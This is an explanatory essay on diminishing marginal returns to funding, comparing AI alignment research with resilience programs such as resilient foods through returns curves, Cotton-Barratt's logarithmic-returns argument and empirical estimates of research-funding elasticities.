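# Diminishing returns in funding alignment research and resilience programs

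## Why the next dollar matters more than the average dollar

Diminishing returns occur when each extra dollar in a field does less good than the dollar before it. This usually happens because funders take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to weaker ones. *Diminishing returns*, an entry in Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary of ideas about charitable giving, gives an example in which increasing funding from nothing to $500,000 probably does more good than increasing it from $4.5 million to $5 million. How fast the value falls matters most when a funder must choose between fields of different sizes, such as alignment research and resilience programs.

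Alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Funding pays for researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Published models that compare this work with resilience programs call it AGI safety, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Resilience programs help society withstand or recover from a catastrophe, through backup food, protection against pandemics or hardened infrastructure. *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) defines resilient foods as those that people can produce without sunlight. These foods, which include mushrooms, would matter after a nuclear war or some other event that darkened the sky for years and ruined ordinary farming.

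Alignment research and resilience programs can both lower the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Alignment research makes one route to that outcome less likely, while resilience programs make it less likely that a disaster leads to it. A funder can therefore compare them by their cost per microprobability, which is the number of dollars needed to lower the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a million.

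### The curve and its slope

A returns curve relates the total resources spent in a field, S, to the total reduction in risk, V. The marginal value is the slope of the curve at a given level of spending, which is the risk reduction from one more dollar. The average value over a range of spending is the risk reduction in that range divided by the dollars spent. To find the marginal value, a funder needs both the curve and the field size, meaning the money or people it counts as already in the field or expects to be there.

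The value of the next dollar can differ greatly from that of the average dollar. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* describes a hypothetical field in which 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value, but one more person would add only 5. The average is still almost 10 after that person joins. Someone deciding whether to join should look at the 5, because the other 10,000 units exist either way. The same reasoning applies to money. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis criticizes existing comparisons of charities because the impact of the next dollar depends on the funding already there, which models built on average cost-effectiveness don't account for.

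### Moving money until the margins are equal

Suppose one more dollar lowers risk by 3 units in alignment research and by 5 in resilience. Moving a dollar from alignment research to resilience then lowers risk by a net 2 units. If both fields have diminishing returns, each such move lowers the marginal value of money in resilience and raises it in alignment research, so the next move gains less. Once the marginal values are equal, moving more money doesn't help. Under the equal-margins rule, money should therefore move until its marginal value is the same everywhere.

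*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy applies the rule to global health. Malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States both save children, but a dollar saves more lives when spent on malaria, where a year's preventive medicine costs roughly $5 to $6.50 per child. So a grantmaker would fund the best malaria opportunities first, then the next best, and begin funding cancer treatment only when another dollar for malaria would save no more lives than a dollar for cancer. No existing philanthropy has enough money to reach that point. In practice, Open Philanthropy estimates the return on the last and least effective dollar it spends, and makes a grant only if it expects a higher return.

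The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on its size. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, gives an example in *How the Donor Compass model works* (2026). Under a worldview that values future generations and is neutral about risk, the model allocates a $10 million budget entirely to a biosecurity fund. When the budget is $100 million, allocated in steps of $10 million, the biosecurity fund gets $60 million and a nuclear-risk fund gets $40 million, because each grant lowers the value of the next one to the same fund. An AI fund that started with about a tenth of their score gets nothing. Marginal returns even out only among the fields that receive money, and a field receives none if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar given to the others.

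The more important field can be the worse place for the next dollar, because it may deserve most of the funding and already have more than its share. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues call AGI safety more important and want more total money spent on it, even though their models favour spending the next dollar on preparing for the loss of industry.

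### Five shapes for the curve

To apply the rule, a funder must assume how the slope changes as a field grows. Five curve shapes cover most of the assumptions in use. In the table, M is the most good money can do in the field, k sets how quickly the curve bends, S₀ is a threshold, and C is absorptive capacity, the most money a field can use well in a given period with the people, organisations and equipment it has.

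| Shape | Total good | Slope | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | V = a ln S | a/S | Each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. |
| Power-law | V = a S^(1−η)/(1−η), for η other than 1 | a S^(−η) | When the field grows by 1 percent, marginal value falls by about η percent. |
| Saturating exponential | V = M(1 − e^(−kS)) | kM e^(−kS) | Each block of spending of a given size removes the same fraction of the risk that money can still remove. |
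| S-shaped or stepped | V = M/(1 + e^(−k(S−S₀))), with a very large k for a step | Steepest at S₀ | Money does little far below the threshold, much near it, and little far above it. |
| Capped by capacity | V = f(S) up to C, then f(C) | f′(S) below C, zero above | Money beyond what the field can use adds nothing in that period. |

Under the power law, marginal value is a S^(−η), which becomes the logarithmic case, a/S, when η is 1. The higher η is, the faster marginal value falls. If a field grows a hundredfold, marginal value falls to a hundredth at η = 1, but only to about a sixth at η = 0.375. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has used both values for different kinds of giving. The essay *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the funder used 0.375 in 2021 to model GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. The funder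 later wrote that it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

As a commenter on the essay points out, when η is 1 or more, the formula implies that the first dollars spent in a field do an infinite amount of good, which is implausible. Cotton-Barratt argued for logarithmic returns in fields with many separate problems of widely varying difficulty, but limited the claim to a middle range and warned that it can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

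The saturating exponential avoids infinities at both ends. The economist Jones (2025) uses it for AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and assumes that part of the risk remains however much is spent. In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent, money can remove half of it, and spending one year's GDP eliminates half of that removable part. The first year's GDP therefore lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points and the second by 0.125. Jones chose these values as a starting point, rather than measuring them, and varied them widely. A year of American output is tens of trillions of dollars, so with these values, increasing a field's funding from $1 million to $100 million lowers the marginal value by less than a thousandth of a percent, compared with 99 percent under the logarithm.

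*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses an S-shaped curve, in which the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly with preparedness, then steeply, then slowly again. The model's success score, a discounted probability, is 0.092 with a starting budget of $400 million, 0.317 with the paper's assumed $4 billion, and 0.668 with $40 billion. The second tenfold increase adds more than the first, whereas logarithmic returns would make both add the same amount. Each dollar still does less good on average in the second range, because that step costs ten times as much.

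A true step is a harder case for the equal-margins rule. A pilot food factory that costs $10 million, for example, produces nothing until it is fully funded. The first dollar adds no value on its own, so a funder who looks only at the next dollar never starts. The right measure here is the average return over the whole step, which is its total value divided by its cost.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for its cross-cause fund assigns each fund a diminishing-returns factor that falls as the fund receives money. Once the factor reaches zero, the fund gets nothing more.

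### A field that grows a hundredfold

The next dollar can be worth much more or much less than the average dollar. Suppose a field grows from $1 million to $100 million under logarithmic returns, with a coefficient a of 1,000 microprobabilities. At $1 million the slope is 1,000 divided by 1,000,000, so a microprobability costs $1,000. At $100 million it costs $100,000. Over the whole range the field spends $99 million to gain 1,000 × ln 100, or about 4,605 microprobabilities, at roughly $21,500 each. The first dollar beyond the initial million is worth about 21 times the average dollar and 100 times the last one. These ratios depend only on the hundredfold growth, so they are the same for any value of a.

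Once the field has received $100 million, a new donor who relies on its average cost to date will expect to buy a microprobability for $21,500 but will pay nearly five times that. The average is accurate, but much of the benefit came from early funding. Doubling funding from $1 million to $2 million bought about 693 microprobabilities, the same as doubling it from $50 million to $100 million, which cost fifty times as much.

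The coefficient a stands for importance times tractability. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do, and tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1 percent increase in resources. If a problem carries a 5 percent risk of existential catastrophe, its importance is 50,000 microprobabilities. If 1 percent more money solves 0.02 percent of it, a is 50,000 × 0.02, or 1,000, as in the example. The rest of the slope, 1/S, measures how neglected the field is. Oehlsen uses importance, neglectedness and tractability when cost-effectiveness is too difficult to estimate directly, and finds that tractability is typically the hardest of the three to assess, which makes a hard to estimate too. The slope splits into a fixed coefficient and 1/S only on the logarithmic curve, because on the other curves tractability changes as the field grows.

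If returns in both fields are logarithmic, the equal-margins rule says to fund each field in proportion to its coefficient. Say the coefficient for alignment research is ten times that for resilience, and the fields have $200 million and $10 million. Alignment research should have ten times as much money as resilience, but it has twenty times as much, so the next dollar does twice as much good in resilience. Resilience keeps an advantage until its funding reaches $20 million. A sudden AI takeover may lower the resilience coefficient. Rethink Priorities lets donors make a similar adjustment by entering a multiplier below 1 for any fund whose work AI developments might undermine.

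### Money spent so far and money spent each year

The symbol S can mean either cumulative spending, a stock that grows over the life of a field, or spending per year, a flow. Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns the total resources invested, because solved problems stay solved, leaving the harder ones for later workers. Oehlsen measures neglectedness by annual spending. For example, work against lead poisoning in poorer countries received about $10 million to $15 million a year.

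*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models safety knowledge as a stock that lowers all later danger, and the computing power devoted to safety research as the flow that builds it. In the baseline, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share that safety research receives. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. On a square-root curve starting from zero, the marginal unit always adds half as much as the average unit.

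Square-root returns to yearly spending also make timing important. If a field turns each year's money into knowledge this way, $40 million in one year adds about 6.3 units (the square root of 40), while $10 million in each of four years adds about 12.6. If returns depended only on total spending, the two schedules would produce the same result. Cook and Corlouer also let the stock of past research lose value, since it can become irrelevant when the methods for building AI change, so a dollar spent a decade ago may count for less than one spent last year.

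Whether we count yearly or cumulative spending can change which field appears to benefit more from the next dollar. Suppose spending has been $10 million a year for twenty years in one field and $20 million a year for two years in another. The older field's yearly spending is half the newer field's, but its cumulative spending is five times as much, at $200 million against $40 million. If returns are logarithmic with equal coefficients, the next dollar does twice as much good in the older field based on yearly spending, but five times as much good in the newer field based on cumulative spending.

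## The case for logarithmic returns

Published models that compare AGI safety with resilient foods assume logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then director of research at Giving What We Can, made the main theoretical case for this rule in a series of posts that began in 2014 with a single problem and moved on to whole fields. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, a guide to the series, he calls the rule an often reasonable first approximation and explains that having both theory and data behind it helps show when it applies to a new area.

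### One problem of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Each problem has a difficulty D, the total resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending more adds nothing. But funders don't know D, so expected returns rise gradually, with each extra dollar slightly raising the chance of solving the problem. The argument doesn't apply to repetitive tasks with a predictable cost, such as giving every child a laptop.

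Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test: a funder doesn't know even the order of magnitude of D if there is no amount X for which they give more than a 30 percent chance that D lies between X and 10X. Such a funder's probability distribution for D is a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a uniform distribution on that scale, from x, the least that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the most it could plausibly take. In his example, the approximation is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

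The chance of success by the time total spending reaches S is the share of the box that spending has covered:

P(S) = ln(S/x) / ln(y/x)

If a problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between x and y, the chance of success grows with the logarithm of total spending S, at a rate of 1/(S ln(y/x)). For example, if the difficulty could be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion, there is a 25 percent chance that it falls in each of the four orders of magnitude. Every doubling of total spending within that range then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

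A funder who has spent S without success knows that D is greater than S. Removing the part of the box below S and scaling up the rest gives a chance of 1/(S ln(y/S)) that one more unit will succeed. In the example, an extra $1 million has a 1.4 percent chance of success after $10 million of failed work and a 0.22 percent chance after $100 million. The chance falls by a factor of about 6.7, compared with 10 before this adjustment. It reaches its lowest point at about $3.7 billion, then rises because the box's sharp upper edge guarantees success by $10 billion.

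Someone who knew nothing about the problem's scale would use a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance that one more unit solves the problem is then α/S, where α sets how quickly large difficulties become unlikely. This chance falls by a factor of exactly 10 when S grows tenfold. Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to estimate the width of a box than α.

Failure may also be less informative than this calculation assumes. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a solver who can't tell whether failure means that the problem is hard or that the approach is wrong. Such a solver may return to an abandoned approach, which never happens in the model when the solver knows the difficulty. Years of failure with the wrong approach are weak evidence about how much the right one would cost.

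In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt allows for problems that may have no solution. If p is the chance that spending y would be enough, tractability becomes p/ln(y/S). Tractability is proportional to p but changes slowly with y. Someone who thinks the problem could take up to 1,000 times as much work as people have already done gets a tractability only three times lower than someone who thinks it could take up to 10 times as much. The formula also fails badly if success isn't yet plausible at anything near current spending, as with sending people to other stars. Critics who believe that alignment research has no workable approach yet are raising this last objection, which changing y does not answer.

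The same post estimates the value of bringing a solution forward when other funders will keep working on the problem. An extra dollar brings the solution forward by about 1/R of a year, where R is yearly spending, so R replaces total spending in the main term. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed that a solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, that yearly spending was $5 billion, and that the chance of success by the time total spending had grown 100-fold was 50 percent. These guesses give about $22 of benefit per dollar.

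### A field with many problems

A research field contains many problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and are not significantly correlated with the benefits. He also assumes that the benefits are not too heavy-tailed, meaning that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. Under these assumptions, he expects both actual progress and the progress a funder would predict in advance to follow a roughly logarithmic curve.

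In the simplest case, researchers solve the easiest problems first, and a problem's benefit doesn't depend on its difficulty. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million each and ten that cost about $100 million each. The three groups cost about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Solving each later group provides about the same benefit as solving the one before but costs about ten times as much.

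Researchers who knew every difficulty and benefit would instead start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. If costs vary much more widely than benefits, these ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, and within some range each order of magnitude contains a similar total benefit. The same argument then gives logarithmic returns, although the range may begin and end at different levels of spending.

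Researchers who knew nothing about the problems might work on all of them in parallel with equal resources. They would still finish the easiest first. Work on the harder problems would already be under way, so finishing the next one would take only the difference between its difficulty and the last one's, multiplied by the number of problems still open. If difficulties are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, these differences grow in proportion to the difficulties, so returns are again roughly logarithmic until few problems remain.

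Cotton-Barratt expects real researchers' efficiency to fall between the best-ratio and parallel cases, because they have partial knowledge. He conjectures that researchers who know the benefits but not the difficulties should work on everything at once and divide resources in proportion to benefit, but he didn't analyse the returns from that rule.

A funder may face a different distribution from a researcher, because a funder chooses among proposals. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows how the number of weaker opportunities determines η, the steepness of diminishing returns. Returns are logarithmic if accepting opportunities half as cost-effective doubles the amount a funder can spend. If it quadruples that amount, η is only 0.5. In a comment on the essay, Cotton-Barratt still favours his own model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but suggests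 that a Pareto distribution may suit research funding because there could be many mediocre projects to fund. He adds that other donors may already have funded the best opportunities, leaving a top tier of roughly equal ones. Either possibility would make marginal value fall more slowly than under logarithmic returns.

### One hundred problems in a spreadsheet

Cotton-Barratt tested parallel work in a spreadsheet. He gave a field 100 problems with equal benefits. The first has a difficulty of 1, and each one after it is 1.05 times as hard as the one before. The hardest has a difficulty of about 125, and all 100 take about 2,610 units of effort. He then doubled the number of problems, keeping the same spacing. The table compares his results with the same 100 problems solved one at a time, easiest first. Because the benefits are equal, this order also puts the problems with the highest ratio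 of benefit to difficulty first.

| Field | Order of work | Solved after 1,000 units | Solved after 2,000 units | Marginal value falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems | Easiest first | 80 | 94 | 2.0 |
| 100 problems | All in parallel | 58 | 81 | 1.4 |
| 200 problems | All in parallel | about 36 | about 51 | 1.9 |

The logarithm predicts that marginal value halves when total effort doubles. Solving the easiest problems first matches this almost exactly, and each doubling of effort in this range solves about 14 more problems. When researchers work on 100 problems in parallel, marginal value falls much less. After 1,000 units, they divide their effort among 42 open problems, but after 2,000 only 19 remain, so each gets more than twice as large a share of the next unit. This partly offsets the greater difficulty of the remaining problems.

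The field with 200 problems is much further from completion. Its hardest problem has a difficulty of about 16,500, and 2,000 units of effort is less than 1 percent of the total it needs, compared with more than three-quarters for the 100-problem field. The number of open problems in the larger field barely changes between 1,000 and 2,000 units, so the factor stays close to 2.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that this departure from the logarithm matters much in practice, because real fields usually open up more questions as they grow. He mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a large mathematical project to list every object of a certain kind, as a possible exception.

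### Evidence from medicine, industry and the history of science

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites supporting data from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Drug approvals offer a simple test. If returns are logarithmic and a field's total resources grow by a steady percentage each year, every doubling of resources takes the same time and adds the same benefit. Yearly output should therefore stay level while yearly spending keeps rising.

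Measured returns on drug research depend on which spending we count. Medical Xpress' *Return on investment slipping in biomedical research, study says* (2015) reports figures from two Johns Hopkins researchers. From 1965, the number of scientists rose more than ninefold and the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's funder of medical research, rose fourfold, while approvals of new drugs a little more than doubled. Returns diminished, but more slowly than the logarithm predicts for steady growth. The budget excludes drug companies' own spending.

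Returns on industry spending fell more steeply. Scannell reports that approvals per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending on drug research and development fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Logarithmic returns would predict this fall if yearly spending had risen a hundredfold. Approvals rose modestly after about 2010, breaking the trend, but each newer drug had fewer eligible patients, partly because companies focused more on rare diseases. The number of approvals therefore doesn't track the health benefit, which a returns curve should measure.

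Experience curves describe how a product's unit cost falls as total production grows, typically by the same percentage with each doubling. If the reduction is 20 percent, a cost of $100 falls to $80 and then to $64. Returns are logarithmic if we count percentage reductions, but not if we count dollars, because the first doubling saves $20 and the second saves $16. Likewise, if each doubling of alignment funding removed a fifth of the remaining risk, a 5 percent risk would fall to 4 percent and then to 3.2 percent. With value measured in microprobabilities, η would be about 1.32, and a hundredfold increase in funding would lower marginal value to about 1/440 of its starting level, compared with 1/100 under logarithmic returns.

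An OECD review of the wider evidence finds considerable agreement that constant research effort doesn't produce constant percentage improvements in measures such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a cornfield. This supports diminishing returns in general, but it also fits many curves other than the logarithm.

The assumption of logarithmic returns can greatly affect an estimate even when nobody has tested it in the field concerned. In *How valuable is medical research?*, Dalton starts from a guess that a year of medical research, costing the equivalent of $600 billion, adds about 2 million years of healthy life annually. Under this assumption, the benefit of doing research earlier decays at the rate funding grows. He puts that rate at 3 percent, so the total benefit is about 33 times the initial annual gain. The result is about $8,500 per year of healthy life, with a rough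 90 percent interval of $2,000 to $36,000. Dalton notes that a field's actual progress should follow the logarithm only if it consists of many small discoveries rather than a few large ones.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, well before Cotton-Barratt, and returned to it in *The law of logarithmic returns and its implications* (1997). In Rescher's version, the number of first-rate results grows with the logarithm of a field's total output. If a field goes from 100 papers to 10,000, its first-rate results only double. To keep producing first-rate results at a steady pace, the field must expand exponentially.

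*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the idea on publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data supported Rescher except in the early phases of both disciplines, where a square-root law fitted better. However, new formulas and theorems in mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns, and the relationship between growth in the number of researchers and growth in first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly. Higher-quality work grew more slowly than lower-quality work, as Rescher had predicted, so counting alignment papers could make returns look healthy even if important results were becoming much harder to obtain.

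### How well alignment research fits

Alignment research has many separate problems, but one of them might account for most of the benefit, which would violate the assumption about heavy tails. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model for such cases, or a hybrid of the two models. Expected returns can still be logarithmic, but years of spending would produce little before one result produced nearly all the benefit. A funder couldn't work out the slope from the field's past achievements, and would have to estimate x, y and p directly.

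The risk might also fall only if several problems are all solved. Cotton-Barratt's model doesn't cover this case because it gives every problem its own benefit. Suppose alignment requires solving two independent problems, and each doubling of spending on both adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving each one. Raising both chances from 10 to 20 percent increases the chance of solving both problems from 1 to 4 percent. Raising them from 50 to 60 percent increases it from 25 to 36 percent, a gain more than three times as large. Spending grows sixteenfold as each chance rises from 10 to 50 percent, but the marginal value of spending falls by a factor of only 3.2.

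Solving the hardest problems may also bring the greatest benefits. For example, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors might be unusually difficult to develop but might also prevent most of the risk. If benefit rises with the square root of difficulty, the easiest-first argument gives an η of 0.5, and a hundredfold increase in funding lowers marginal value to a tenth. If benefit rises in direct proportion to difficulty, returns don't diminish at all. But Cotton-Barratt observes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the greatest benefits, in which case marginal value falls faster than the logarithm predicts.

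In the fusion example, a dollar is valuable because it brings the solution forward. An alignment solution, however, may be worth very little if it arrives after the AI system that needed it, so what matters is whether total work reaches D by that deadline. According to a 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, less work will have been done if the deadline comes early, so a marginal unit of work is worth more. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of an early deadline, by which the field will have spent $500 million, and a 75 percent chance of a late one, by which it will have spent $5 billion. Under the logarithm, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much in the early scenario, which accounts for 77 percent of the dollar's expected value despite being less likely.

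Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithm can fail near a field's beginning or end, and it does for his own set of 100 problems when researchers start with the easiest. At first there are many easy problems of similar difficulty, so doubling effort from 2 units to 4 lowers marginal value by less than a tenth, whereas the logarithm predicts a drop of half. After 2,610 units of effort, every problem is solved, but the logarithm still predicts about 14 more solutions from the next doubling.

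The failure at the beginning is more relevant to alignment research, which is much younger than the mature disciplines on which Rescher's law is based. If the field is still in a phase like the one Wagner-Döbler found in early mathematics and physics, a square-root curve may describe it better. If both curves start with the same marginal value, the next dollar after a hundredfold increase in funding would be worth ten times as much on the square-root curve as on the logarithmic one.

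## The case for measuring the curve instead of assuming it

A funder who doesn't trust a theoretical argument for the logarithm can estimate η from data or ask experts in the field to draw the curve. Studies of research funding usually report an elasticity, b, which is the percentage by which output grows when funding grows by 1 percent. If output is proportional to F^b, where F is funding, then the output from one more dollar is proportional to F^(b−1), so η = 1 − b. If the elasticity is 0.43, η is 0.57, and a hundredfold increase in funding lowers marginal value to about a fourteenth of what it was.

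Fitting this formula still means assuming a shape. Whenever b is above zero, η is below 1, so the formula can never produce exactly logarithmic returns, but a logarithmic curve can look like a power law over a short range. If output is proportional to ln(S/x), where x is the least spending that achieves anything, its elasticity is 1/ln(S/x). The elasticity is 0.43 when the field has spent about ten times x, and 0.22 when it has spent a hundred times x. To tell the two curves apart, a researcher has to check whether the elasticity falls as funding rises.

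### Papers per researcher

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the grants and publications of 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. All had won grants in 2002 from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a federal funder. For the number of papers over four years, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and evolution, and 0.84 in chemistry. For the number of very highly cited papers, b ranged from 0.22 to 0.43. Funding never explained more than 28 percent of the variation between researchers, and those whose grants later increased didn't publish more on average.

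A single power law may not describe even these data. Below about $25,000 a year, animal biologists' output hardly seemed to change with funding. When Fortin and Currie fitted only the researchers above that level, b rose from 0.40 to 0.98, which lowers η from 0.60 to almost zero.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample of 12,720 researchers in Quebec. It compared their grants from 1998 to 2012 with their papers, citation rates and highly cited papers from 2000 to 2013, in health, social science, and natural science and engineering. In the full data, b ran from 0.079 to 0.321, so η was between 0.68 and 0.92, close to the logarithmic value of 1. Without statistical outliers, b ran from 0.27 to 1.22. In natural science and engineering, dropping 60 of 3,142 researchers raised b for papers from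 0.32 to 0.92. A hundredfold increase in funding lowers marginal value to about 1/23 of its original level under the first estimate and to about 70 percent under the second.

The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in natural science and engineering, who received about 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published about 5 times as much. Mongeon and colleagues found many deans and department heads among them, whose grants may have supported work that other people published.

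Able researchers also attract more money, which makes funding look more productive than it is. In *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem by comparing each investigator's better-funded and worse-funded years, which removed the effect of lasting differences in ability. They studied 240 investigators with 1,544 grants at a small, highly selective American university between 2000 and 2010. They credited a grant with any paper the investigator wrote with a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher whom the grant had paid. To limit bias from recent success attracting funding, they also used predictors of grant size, such as the growth of national funding in the discipline.

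For a single grant, the estimated elasticity was 0.43 for the number of papers and 0.27 for their quality, measured by the average impact factor of the journals, a score based on citations. Doubling a grant yields about 35 percent more papers from it. But doubling the investigator's other grants lowers the first grant's papers by about 12 percent, perhaps because each grant brings its own administration and deadlines. If all the grants double, each yields only about 18 percent more papers, which implies an η of 0.76 instead of 0.57. A funder that studied only its own grants would underestimate how fast returns diminish as everyone's funding grows.

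Across an investigator's total funding, the elasticity was 0.33 for papers and −0.11 for average impact factor, so more money bought more papers, but in less cited journals. The two figures add up to 0.22 for papers weighted by impact factor, or an η of 0.78. A logarithmic curve would require the elasticity to fall at high levels of funding, but Mairesse and colleagues found that it didn't. Investigators with more than $1 million a year published, if anything, slightly more than the power law predicted.

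| Data | b for number of papers | Implied η |
|---|---|---|
| 374 Canadian grantees, by field | 0.39 to 0.84 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| 12,720 Quebec researchers, by field | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Quebec researchers without outliers | 0.40 to 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.60 |
| American university, per grant | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| American university, per investigator | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In 2017 the National Institutes of Health tried to use a curve like these to set policy. Its analysts had found that citation-weighted output rose more slowly than an index of how many grants an investigator held. The agency proposed capping the index so that it could fund more early-career and mid-career scientists, but dropped the cap after protests. Mairesse and colleagues fault the analysis for ignoring differences in ability. Their own elasticity for total funding is 0.44 before correcting for ability and 0.33 after, so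 the omission probably made large laboratories look better than they were.

### From one researcher's papers to a whole field's risk

These elasticities all describe how much more one researcher publishes with a bigger budget, but a field grows mostly by adding people. If a funder doubles a field by giving grants of the same size to twice as many equally able researchers, the number of papers doubles too. In that case η is zero for the field, whatever it is for each researcher. It rises above zero if the newcomers are weaker or repeat what others are doing, and studies of individual researchers don't measure either effect. The Canadian grants also paid for students, supplies and fieldwork while the professor's own hours stayed fixed, which alone would make returns diminish. A grant that pays an alignment researcher's salary also buys that researcher's hours.

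Papers are also only a step towards lower risk. Suppose risk reduction is proportional to the number of papers raised to a power c. Then η = 1 − bc, so with b at 0.33 and c at 0.5, η is about 0.84. If risk reduction instead grows with the logarithm of the number of papers, η is exactly 1 for any value of b, because ln(F^b) equals b ln F and the elasticity b only scales the curve without changing how quickly returns diminish. In that case, a better estimate of b wouldn't help a funder estimate η. Mongeon and colleagues also warn that research output isn't the same as benefit to society, and that their data can't establish causation.

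The studies are more useful for dividing money within a field than between fields. Fortin and Currie estimated that one researcher's best paper received 14 percent fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from two randomly chosen researchers who each had half the funding. Results vary so much between researchers that funding a second one was worth more than doubling the first one's budget. If a few discoveries account for most of the progress in alignment, this supports making many small grants, but it doesn't show whether the next grant should go to alignment or to resilience.

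### Harder ideas and duplicated work

Growth economists measure research across whole industries, which is closer to the scale of a field. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) expresses the growth rate as the number of effective researchers multiplied by research productivity. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its level then.

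Productivity can fall because later ideas cost more or because people working in parallel duplicate each other. A common form in growth economics gives each effect its own exponent. If K is the stock of knowledge and x is yearly research effort, knowledge grows each year by

dK/dt = c x^λ K^(−β)

where c is a constant. When β is above zero, each advance makes the next one more expensive. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of people working at the same time less than doubles progress.

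Suppose a field starts with almost no knowledge and spends the same amount every year for T years. Its knowledge is then proportional to (T x^λ)^(1/(1+β)). The elasticity with respect to yearly spending is λ/(1+β), so if benefit is proportional to knowledge,

η = 1 − λ/(1+β)

If researchers don't duplicate work and ideas don't get harder to find, λ is 1, β is 0 and returns don't diminish. η is 0.5 if only duplication occurs (λ = 0.5) or if ideas only get harder to find (β = 1), and 0.75 if both happen. Returns become logarithmic if the cost of the next advance rises exponentially with K, which is faster than any fixed β allows.

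Duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find can each produce the same η, but they call for different spending plans. Spreading the same money over more years avoids much of the loss from duplication, for example when returns grow with the square root of yearly spending, but it doesn't help if the only problem is that ideas get harder to find.

The chip data can't separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, because the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge rose together. If λ were 0.5, eighteen times as many researchers would do only about 4.2 times as much effective work. Ideas becoming harder to find would then explain a 4.2-fold fall in productivity, and duplication would explain the rest.

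As with experience curves, how fast returns fall also depends on the unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find under Bloom and colleagues' specification, but asks why that should be the benchmark. Suppose the twentieth doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as the first. Each researcher then contributes an eighteenth as much of a doubling. But the twentieth doubling adds about 524,000 times as many transistors as the first, or roughly 29,000 times as many per researcher. Returns therefore diminish if progress is measured in doublings but increase steeply if it is measured in transistors. A funder comparing alignment research with resilience measures progress in microprobabilities, and the history of chips doesn't show whether these behave more like doublings or transistors.

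### Jones's function from spending to risk

Jones avoids the problem of counting papers or ideas by writing risk directly as a function of spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people, and x is the amount each person spends. How effective the spending is depends on α. Since α is hard to judge directly, Jones derives it from ξ, which is easier to judge and is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP. If the danger arrives in T years and yearly GDP per person is 1, then αN = −T ln(1 − ξ). At the baseline values of ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, αN is about 6.9.

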